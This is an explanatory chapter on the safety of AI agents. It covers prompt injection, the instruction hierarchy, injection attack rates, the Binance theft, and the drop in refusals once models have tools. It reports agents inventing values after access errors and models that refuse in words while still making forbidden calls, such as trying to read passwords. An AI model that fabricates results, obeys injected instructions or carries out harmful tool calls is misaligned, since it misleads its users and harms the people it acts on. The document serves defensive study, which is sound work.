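Agents sometimes assert a wrong or unsupported value even when the error message is in the context. This happened in 15.3% of the runs in which the operating system denied access. Some of these agents may have taken the wrong number from another file by mistake, but others could have made the value up.

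Kaynar and colleagues tested the effect of adding a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the tool denied permission, and from 13% to 7% when it required a login. When the tool returned partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%. The instruction could help only where the agent had a visible failure to report, so the agents could have avoided at least some of the fabrications after visible errors by using what was already in their context.

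When an agent can't open a file and guesses a number instead, that doesn't prove it intended to mislead the user. If training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "the file is unavailable" earns nothing. Such training could teach a model to produce a number whenever it can.

A run would be better evidence of intent to conceal if the model wrote in its reasoning that a file was missing, considered whether to tell the user, and decided not to. Omitting a known obstacle is closer to this than adding up half a table, but a model may also omit it because it treats the problem as unimportant. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the missing file matters to the user. If it then reports that the file is missing, poor judgement is a more likely explanation for the earlier omission than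 concealment.

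## Instructions that arrive inside tool results

A tool result can contain text that someone wrote to make the agent follow them instead of its user or operator (the organisation that runs the agent). This is called prompt injection. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden line asking for a month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise their inbox, the agent reads that line and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing which of them use an agent.

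(Some companies also speak of "direct" prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the operator's rules. Here the term covers only text that arrives through a tool.)

### Why the model has no built-in boundary

The context is a single sequence of tokens. The harness labels each part with role markers, which are special tokens that show whether the text comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. The model processes these markers like any other tokens, and they affect what it writes only because it learned in training to respond differently to text with different labels.

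Ordinary software can enforce a boundary between instructions and data, but a language model has no separate channel for each. A program that looks up a borrower, for example, can send the database the query and the borrower's name separately. The database will then never run the name as SQL, even if somebody has typed a command into the name field.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how well role markers work inside models. They trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations which of five role markers surrounded a passage of web text. They used the same passages with every marker, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but was marked as a tool result. The classifiers assigned only a 9% to 20% probability, depending on the model, to the text being tool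 output, and mostly identified it as the user's.

In 1,000 simulated attempts to steal data through an agent, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifiers detected the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time when they detected the most. This is a correlation, and text that sounds like a user may also be persuasive for other reasons. But it supports Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models infer where a text comes from largely by how it sounds.

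### False facts, injected instructions and harmful requests

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with two other problems. The table shows all three in the library example.

| Problem | Example | What goes wrong | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | A web page gives Harwick's population as 52,900 | The agent does the librarian's task with a wrong number | Check another source |
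| Prompt injection | A web page tells AI agents to email the list of borrowers to a stranger | The agent does a stranger's task | Ignore the instruction and tell the librarian |
| Harmful request | A librarian asks for a neighbour's borrowing history, to embarrass them | The agent does a task that the librarian has no right to give | Refuse |

A false fact can do as much damage as an injected instruction. If a user tells an agent to pay an invoice that contains the wrong account number, the agent will send the money to the wrong person. Training the agent to ignore commands in documents would not prevent the payment, because the agent obeyed only its user.

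### Setting up a project from its own instructions

The rule "Never follow instructions found in data" is meant to prevent prompt injection, but if applied strictly it would also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Suppose a developer at the Harwick library service asks a coding agent to set up a catalogue program that another town has published. The project includes a file with the steps: install four packages, create a settings file, and run the tests. The agent reads this file through a tool, so the steps are instructions found in data, and the rule would forbid the agent from following them.

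The agent should follow the setup steps in the file because the developer, who has authority over it, asked for the project to be set up, and these steps are how to do it. If the file also included a step to upload the developer's passwords, the request wouldn't cover it, because setting up a catalogue doesn't require sending passwords anywhere. That step and the legitimate ones may all be plain commands in the same numbered list, so the agent can't tell them apart by their wording. It should go by whether someone with authority over it has, in effect, asked for the step.

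*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines its terms so that no message is inherently an instruction or data. In its example, the operator forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and the agent then reads an email. The email contains nothing for the agent to act on in one version of the conversation, but in the other, the same email implies a directive to share the details, which conflicts with the operator's rule.

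Some steps are hard to classify. The project's file might tell the agent to switch off a security setting or install a package from an unfamiliar site. The project may need this, but the developer may never have read the file. The agent could ask, but a developer who delegated forty steps doesn't want to be asked about each one.

An authorised step can still be dangerous. If one of the four packages contains malicious code, the agent will install it while doing what the developer wanted. Deciding whose instructions count doesn't prevent this, so the harness would need another protection, such as running the project in a sandbox.

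### The order of authority

Developers train models to settle conflicts between instructions by rank. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, called the "chain of command", and who controls each level. The model's provider sets rules that nobody below can override. The company that builds an application can add its own instructions within those rules. Users can give instructions within both, and tool results rank below all three.

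| Source of the text | Who controls it | Example in Harwick |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's rules | The company that developed the model | Safety rules that apply to every customer |
| Operator's instructions | The library service | "Never reveal who has borrowed a book." |
| User's messages | The librarian | "List the overdue books." |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the page, file or record | Any instruction on a web page |

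Research papers often simplify this. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* uses the order

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

where ≻ means "outranks" and history is the earlier conversation. A tool result has no authority of its own in this order, but as the project example shows, a user can ask the agent to carry out what it contains.

The order of priority matters only when instructions conflict, and the model can sometimes satisfy both instructions. In one example from *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to follow the order, the system instruction bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for its definition. The sample reply defines a "picture element" instead. If two conflicting instructions have equal rank, the later one replaces the earlier.

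*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models performed much worse when instructions conflicted, and stating in the prompt which instructions take priority helped little. In another study it cites, models responded more to social signs of authority than to the intended ranking. This fits the finding that models identify a text's source by its style. The paper concludes that models are unlikely to follow the ranking reliably without further training.

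The usual ranks may also be too coarse for agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege by how far the system's designer trusts its source, and criticises deriving it from a few fixed role labels. Harwick's own staff handbook and an anonymous blog comment would both reach the model labelled as tool results, even though the library service trusts the handbook far more.

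### Attack success rates in 2026

An attacker can usually try more than once, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt works independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The next table lists results from 2026. The last column applies only where the developer also tested the model with safeguards against prompt injection.

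| Test | Model | Attempts | Attack success | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% | |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.4% / 3.6% / 4.8% | |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | 9.2% | |
| OpenAI's tests of attacks through tools | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average over attempts | 3.77% | |
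| Operating a computer by its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Operating a computer by its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Restricted coding environment | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% | |
| Adaptive attack on coding agents | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 31 scenarios (9.26% of attempts) | 18 scenarios (2.05%) |
| Adaptive attack on coding agents | Claude Opus 5 | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 27 scenarios (2.68%) | 11 scenarios (0.39%) |
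| Adaptive attack on coding agents | Claude Sonnet 5 | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 7 scenarios (0.3%) | 5 scenarios (0.09%) |

The security company Gray Swan developed the benchmark with several AI companies and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It contains 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, taken from public competitions and chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic reports that most other companies' models failed within 15 attempts between 24% and 53% of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each company's models ran with different safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that competition participants had targeted directly, since attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it.

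The formula predicts that an attack that works on Opus 4.6 in 17.8% of single attempts would almost certainly work within 200, but the measured rate was 78.6%, probably because attacks failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. The environment also matters a great deal, since the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. These figures come from the model's February system card, as reported by VentureBeat.

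Fable 5.1 was still most vulnerable when it operated a computer by its screen. On the benchmark, attacks in that setting succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0% with other tools. Anthropic tested browsing agents with attacks it had first generated against the older Claude Opus 4.7, and reports that these attacks still succeed against newer models that lack additional safeguards.

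TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of users' own attempts to override the rules and 3.77% of attacks that arrived through tools. The two smaller versions, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of attacks through tools. These rates come from test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in ordinary use. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol.

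An attack's success can depend as much on the attacker's skill as on the target model. OpenAI compared human testers with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks, on the same set of scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target. The humans succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that nobody has tried hard enough. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which people and adaptive attacks reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

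The successful attacks behind Fable 5.1's 9.26% rate in the coding test were all against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a separate filter for requests that look like hacking, and when it triggers, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1. This happened in 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the filter left the agent more exposed to injected instructions. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the switch made no visible difference.

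Even the result of zero in 369 should be read with some caution, because Gray Swan had trained its attacker on these scenarios against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better.

### Training the model and limiting what text can trigger

Training makes an agent less likely to obey an injected instruction without taking away any of its tools, but some attacks still work. Suppose an injected email succeeds once in a thousand attempts, which is roughly Fable 5.1's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. If an attacker sends it to a thousand inboxes that agents summarise, and the attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of working at least once.

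Filters can catch some of the remaining attacks. Anthropic runs classifiers that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and the last column of the coding rows shows their effect. In Claude Code, a second classifier checks the model's outgoing tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat both. This makes an attack harder, but both are learned classifiers and can make mistakes, possibly on the same attack.

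Another approach is to assume that some injected text will get through and to restrict what it can do. Lee (2026), a Korean lawyer, recommends this to companies in the column *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*. Lee argues that telling an agent to ignore outside commands isn't enough, and that the system itself should limit which records the agent can reach and where it can send them. An agent that summarises documents doesn't need the full customer list or permission to write to arbitrary addresses.

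For Harwick, the harness could allow emails only to addresses in the staff directory. A web page could still cause the model to write an email to a stranger, but the harness would block it whether or not the model detected the attack. However, the agent could no longer answer a member of the public who writes in from a new address.

In a stricter design, the model chooses its steps before it reads any untrusted text, and the harness then runs only those steps. This suits the question about loans per resident, because the agent can plan to search for the population, query the database and divide. A malicious page could supply a false population but could not add a step that sends an email. But the agent loses much of its advantage over a scripted workflow, because it can't change its plan when a search fails.

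This design also fails in the project example, because the steps are in the file and the agent can't choose them before reading it. The developer could let the agent read the file but run the steps only in a sandbox that contains no passwords and allows downloads only from approved sites. That would stop most of the damage from a malicious step, but the project's setup would fail if a legitimate package came from an unapproved site. Limits therefore cause little trouble when an agent does the same few things every day, but much more when it has to find out what to do from what it reads.

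### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributes the theft to the North Korean group TraderTraitor (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*). One step in the theft involved an AI tool that belonged to Binance.

The attack on Binance began in June. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own account, in which the preparations included a sham job interview, a doctored developer tool and one of the exchange's own AI tools. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* adds that on 20 October the attacker used the AI tool to help reach two more engineers' computers.

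Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that this was the only new element. The other steps relied on a fake recruiter, a malicious file, a poisoned package manager, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Lee, writing the day before Binance published its account, thought the hackers had probably used AI tools of their own. Lee may still be right, but Segal's point makes the theft poor evidence that the hackers needed such tools.

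Segal's account is also poor evidence about prompt injection, because it doesn't involve a document or web page that redirected the AI tool. An attacker who controls an engineer's computer may be able to type requests into the company's AI tool as that engineer, which the tool would receive as user messages. A model that followed the order of authority perfectly would still follow the requests, because the role marker on those messages identifies the account, not the person typing. Lee makes a similar point about access in general, that a valid login doesn't make the work behind it legitimate. Training a model to distrust tool results wouldn't prevent this kind of attack, but limits on what the tool can reach would apply no matter who gives the instruction.

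In a situation much like the project example, candidates can't easily recognise a fake coding interview, because a real one also normally involves downloading and running someone else's code. Segal's main advice is to run unvetted code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. The same precaution would protect a coding agent that installs a malicious package at its user's request.

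## Why models refuse less when they can act

An agent should refuse a harmful request from its own user, such as the librarian's request for a neighbour's borrowing history. Developers have long trained models to refuse harmful requests in conversation, but many models refuse them less often once they have tools.

Without tools, the model can refuse the librarian only in words, for example by writing "I can't help with that." With a database tool, refusing also means not making the call. A model can do either without the other:

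| | The model makes no call | The model queries the neighbour's loans |
|---|---|---|
| Its text declines | A full refusal | A refusal in words only |
| Its text doesn't decline | No query, but perhaps a harmful written answer | Full compliance |

### Declining in words while making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often models give a refusal in words only. Let F be the set of forbidden calls that a model attempts, and let R be 1 if its final text declines the request and reveals no protected data. The text and the action conflict when

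R = 1 and F ≠ ∅

Researchers gave six large models harmful requests in fields such as medicine, finance and law. With an ordinary system prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its written reply but still attempted a forbidden tool call in 21% of runs, and the other five models did so in 2% to 8%. When the prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. When the prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, they still refused in writing while attempting a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with that prompt.

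Some of these refusals may have been reactions to what the call returned. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial, so the final text may only have reported the block. In other runs, the model may have retrieved a record and then declined to repeat it because it was confidential.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a tool for fetching a web page that would help with a harmful request. They counted only refusals written in the same turn as a call, and found them alongside 33.6% of the calls the models made. Fetching a public page does little damage by itself, though, unlike exporting patient records.

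### The same requests under five conditions

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) investigated what causes the change by giving eight open models the same harmful requests under five conditions. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with the tools to carry them out.

1. Chat: the model has no tools and answers in text.
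2. Agent prompt: the system prompt encourages tool use, but there are no tools.
3. Tools visible: the context describes the relevant tools, but the model must answer in ordinary prose.
4. Tools visible, mixed instructions: the same, except that the system prompt still includes an instruction to make tool calls.
5. Told to act: the model has the tools and an instruction to use them for the task.

The table gives the share of requests that each model refused.

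| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Tools visible, mixed | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
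| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |

Models refused less when told to act than they did in chat, with drops of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent prompt alone had no consistent effect, but every model refused less once it could see the tools, even though it was supposed to answer in prose. Showing the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of each model's total drop, or 35% to 88% with the mixed instructions.

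Part of the drop could come from how the researchers counted refusals. In chat, another language model judged the text, but with tools, the researchers checked whether the model called the tools that the harmful task needed. The second method counts a harmful answer in prose as a refusal, which makes the drop look smaller. It also counts a harmless first call to one of those tools as compliance, which makes the drop look larger.

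Gong and colleagues found that tool instructions push Qwen3-8B towards making a call. Such a push may explain why merely seeing a tool makes a model refuse less, since a refusal would have to overcome it. Rodríguez and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they can't say which stage of training produces the gap.

### Whether the model still registers the harm

A model might refuse less because tool descriptions obscure the harm in a request. Rodríguez and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activations just before the model begins its reply. They computed a direction much as Gong and colleagues did for tool calls, but from the average activations on harmful and benign requests:

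r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

For a new request with activations x, the harm reading is h = x · r. A higher h means the activations look more like those for harmful requests.

A direction computed from chat correctly ranked pairs of one harmful and one benign request in tool form 75.8% to 91.3% of the time, depending on the model. A direction computed from tool prompts did about as well on chat. So the models still carry information about harm when they have tools.

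The researchers compared refusal rates at the same value of h. With tools, the models refused almost no requests below a certain value and almost all requests above it. Their refusal rate in chat varied much less across the range. The threshold, meaning the value of h at which a model refuses half the time, was higher with tools than in chat for all eight models. For five of them, the chat threshold was lower than the value of any harmful request in the test.

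The difference was largest for the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, where refusal was 43 to 98 percentage points less common with tools than in chat. For most models, the difference was much smaller in the highest third. In Harwick, an agent might look up the neighbour's loans but still refuse to publish every reader's home address.

The higher threshold is less certain than the finding that the information survives, because comparing thresholds assumes that h means the same thing in both settings. The chat and tool directions were partly aligned, with cosine similarities from 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 would mean the same direction. The two settings also seem to rely on partly different neurons. In the seven models where the researchers could test this, disabling the neurons most specific to one setting weakened that setting's harm signal more than disabling the other setting's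 neurons did.

Refusals were also easier to break when the models had tools. In the same seven models, an automated attack broke 20% to 100% of refusals with tools within 40 steps, compared with 0% to 92% of refusals in chat.

### Restoring the weakened signal

If the gap came mainly from a weaker internal signal, restoring the signal should close it. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried this with five open models. They wrote matched requests for chat and for tool use in finance, healthcare, education and law, and used fixed rules to identify unsafe calls. The last column of the table gives the share of unsafe calls that disappeared when they restored the signal.

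| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 90% |

The two middle columns are close. Qwen made an unsafe call on 54.4% of all harmful requests and on 51.9% of those it had refused in chat, so its refusal in chat barely predicted what it would do with tools. Command R's figures are low only because it rarely called a tool. It did so on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

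Gupta and colleagues computed their signal from the difference between harmful and benign chat requests. The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, all but Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. They then used activation patching to set the signal in each tool run to its value in the matching chat run. This reversed only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, though Gemma had made only about 40 unsafe calls in this test.

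Most of the reversals happened because the model stopped calling a tool, and 80% to 96% of the calls the patched models still made were unsafe. So the signal affects whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal further, enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls, also removed 87% to 90% of calls on benign requests.

These results are evidence against the idea that tools simply weaken the signal, but they are compatible with a higher threshold for refusal. If tools raise the threshold, a signal restored to its chat level could still be too weak to produce a refusal. Gupta and colleagues call their direction a refusal direction and Rodríguez and colleagues call theirs a harm direction, but both subtract the average for benign requests from the average for harmful ones.

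The intervention was also narrow, changing only one direction at one layer. Removing that direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more in chat, the opposite of what one would expect if the direction simply produced refusals. The tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so the chat and tool versions differed in wording as well as in the tools available.

### Retrieved pages and the decision to fetch one

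Tools can also make a model's written answers more harmful. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models harmful requests along with real web pages on the same subjects. The pages contained no planted instructions. A language model rated the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the model had | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
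| No page | 1.80 |
| The page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| The page fetched with a tool in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| The page fetched earlier, before the harmful request | 2.44 |
| A fetched page that warns against the harmful act | 2.25 |
| A fetched page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |

Most of the increase came from reading about the subject, and fetching the page for the harmful request added a little more. Even a page of warnings made answers more harmful. The researchers suggest that any page on the subject can activate related knowledge the model learned in training. In support, they found that the harmful details were often absent from the page and that masking the subject's key terms restored refusals.

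The effect was much smaller in most closed models. Warning pages raised the average by 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which refused most of these requests, but by 0.39 and 0.61 in two versions of Gemini.

A model could avoid this problem by not fetching the page. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, the seven models fetched a page for 7.8% to 89.9% of harmful requests, compared with 95% to 100% of requests to summarise the same page. They therefore took the user's purpose into account, though some did so only slightly. But not fetching a page doesn't guarantee a safe answer:

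P(harm) = P(call) · P(harm | call) + P(no call) · P(harm | no call)

Mistral-7B gave harmful answers about 67% of the time, even though it fetched the fewest pages. Its answer was harmful every time it fetched a page and 64.5% of the time when it didn't (0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645 ≈ 0.67). About 88% of the harmful answers therefore came from parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training. A test that counted only calls would miss these answers and rank Mistral-7B safest.

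A harmless answer isn't necessarily a refusal either. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested ten models, four of them closed, in seven languages. On average, the models fetched pages for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages. Of the harmless answers they checked from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model cited language difficulties or produced nothing usable.

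### Models that work with images

Larger closed models also show the gap. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested eleven models on harmful requests that came with a picture. The tools could zoom in, label objects, read text and run Python on the image, but they couldn't carry out the harmful act, so any harm came from the written answer. The table shows how often models failed to refuse, averaged over three benchmarks.

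| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% | 39.8% |
| Average of six open models | 40.7% | 47.7% |

All eleven models failed to refuse more often with tools, though the increase was much smaller than for most of the models that Rodríguez and colleagues told to act. The increase also appeared outside the researchers' harness. Google's own version of Gemini 3 Flash with built-in image tools failed to refuse 48.2% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version.

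The content of the tool results doesn't seem to be the main cause. When a fake zoom tool returned the original picture unchanged, the models failed about as often as with a real one (34.2% and 34.0%). Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request loses influence as tool results pile up after it. Failures rose with the number of calls, but this could be partly because a model that refuses at once has no reason to make more calls. Every model refused more often when the request and picture were repeated just before the final answer, which is better evidence for their explanation.

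### From "safe in chat" to "safe as an agent"

A developer who has tested a model only in conversation might reason like this:

1. The model refuses nearly all harmful requests in chat.
2. A model that refuses a request in chat will also decline to carry it out when it has tools.
3. Therefore, the model will carry out very few harmful requests as an agent.

The second premise is false. With the same weights, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in chat and 9.6% when told to act. The first premise may well be true, and the conclusion would follow if both were.

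There was never a strong reason to expect the second premise to hold. A model's behaviour depends on its whole context, and adding tools changes the opening instructions S even if the user's question q stays the same. A chat test measures the first of these probabilities, while the safety of an agent depends on the second:

P(refusal in words | S_chat, q) and P(no harmful call | S_tools, q)

Even in chat, the instructions matter. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from its claude.ai website.

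Chat tests give some evidence of which models will be safer agents when the harm is in what the agent writes, but only weak evidence when the harm is in the tool call itself. With the image tools, the eleven models rank in almost the same order with and without tools. When the harm was in the call, Gemma-4-12B refused 78.0% of the requests it was told to act on and Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.6%, although the two had refused almost equally often in chat.

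The problem also arises when requests aren't openly harmful. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu (2026) gave two models rules for handling financial transactions. Both followed the rules perfectly when they could only respond in text, but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they had tools.

### Model size, reasoning and training for agents

Many of these models are small, and the gap may shrink as models improve. The modest increases in Claude and GPT-5.4 suggest this, but they come from a test where the tools only inspected pictures. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compared matched requests in ordinary form and as tool operations, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 80.7% of the ordinary requests and 69.9% of the tool operations. Among the open models, size was a poor predictor of how much refusals fell. When told to act, Llama-3.1-70B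 lost more refusals than the smaller Gemma-4-12B.

Researchers also often switched reasoning off, as Rodríguez and colleagues did where they could, and the results might differ for a model that reasons before it calls a tool. But Cartagena and Teixeira allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and still found many forbidden calls. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an attempt to manipulate it and wrote that it shouldn't help bypass security. It then tried to read four passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the system's access controls would check whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the calls.

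Claude's reasoning had some merit. An employee who can query a database usually has permission to use it, so an agent at work can reasonably accept some requests that it would decline from a stranger in chat. This might justify part of the gap in refusals for borderline requests, but it doesn't justify carrying out tasks that are plainly meant to cause harm.

The most promising response is to train models to refuse when they act as agents. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) made refusal an action that the model takes by calling a special tool. Training with this tool and an optional safety check halved Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful tasks, from 0.18 to 0.09. GPT-4o and GPT-5 received the tool and new instructions without any training, and their recorded refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to over 90%. GPT-5 improved less than this suggests, because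 its harm score was only 0.11 out of 1 even when it had no recorded refusals. The two models also began to refuse 19% and 24% of benign tasks, respectively.

Ordinary refusal training can help too. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, training on examples of written refusals without tool calls cut harmful fetches by 20 to 62 points in three of the seven models and barely affected benign fetches. In the other four, it reduced or disrupted legitimate tool use.

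Newer commercial models show some progress. Anthropic tests malicious use of its coding and computer-use agents separately. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four OpenAI models in five scientific harnesses on 50 harmful chemistry requests. The table shows the largest increase in harmful compliance that any harness caused, compared with the same model on its own.

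| Model | Plain requests | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +70 points | +20 points |
| GPT-5.5 | +46 points | +58 points |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | +18 points | +56 points |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0 points | +28 points |

On plain requests, the gap had disappeared by GPT-6-Luna. But an adaptive attack, which changes its approach after each reply, succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% when it was in a harness. The attack already worked on 56% of requests against GPT-5.2 without a harness, so that model's smaller increase doesn't show that it resists attacks better. The harnesses changed the instructions and the number of model calls as well as the tools, so Lee and colleagues can't say which change weakened the refusals.

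## What a test of an agent measures

A refusal test in chat is a poor guide to what the same model does with tools. In the same way, a test of one agent is only a limited guide to another agent built on the same model. A result such as "GPT-6 Astra, 62.5%" names only the model. Let m be the model, h the harness, u the tools, and e the environment, meaning the computers, files and websites that the tools reach. On a test with N tasks, the expected score is

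S(m, h, u, e) = (1/N) · Σ P(the grader accepts the run on task i | m, h, u, e)

A difference between two scores can be attributed to the models only if h, u and e are the same for both. The grader also affects the scores, as the faulty reference queries in text-to-SQL tests showed.

### Changing only the harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a typical example of how the harness, or agent program, affects a model's score. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The paper also cites a leaderboard on which a single model's scores differ by up to nearly 48 points between harnesses. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists results on the command-line test Terminal-Bench for each combination of model and harness.

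Two runs in the same harness can also differ, so part of any gap between harnesses may be chance. To measure how much, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. At the median, switching the harness changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Repeating the run also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

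No harness was best on average, but some did unusually well or badly with particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two on a larger set of 445 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of them on the hard tasks. The first gap probably arose because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length, and OpenCode didn't. Responses were cut off this way in 34 of OpenCode's runs, and 33 of those runs failed.

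Ewington-Pitsos (2026), in *ShellBench*, found that the choice of harness had an equally small average effect on everyday office and household tasks. Across 12 models, the five harnesses averaged between 42.9% and 45.2%. Changing the harness could still move a single model's score by nearly 10 points, according to a news report by 張子恆 (2026), in *日常生活成AI最大考驗？*. OpenClaw, whose developers announced the benchmark (Koc, 2026, in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*), had the highest average, but its lead was too small to matter much.

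Some of the largest published score gaps come from small samples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed one harness setting in a simulated customer-service test, and GPT-4o's score fell from 66.7% to 40.0%. The drop was four tasks out of 15, and the paper estimates the noise in a single run at about two tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models on 642 tasks with three harnesses, and accuracy barely changed between harnesses for two of the models.

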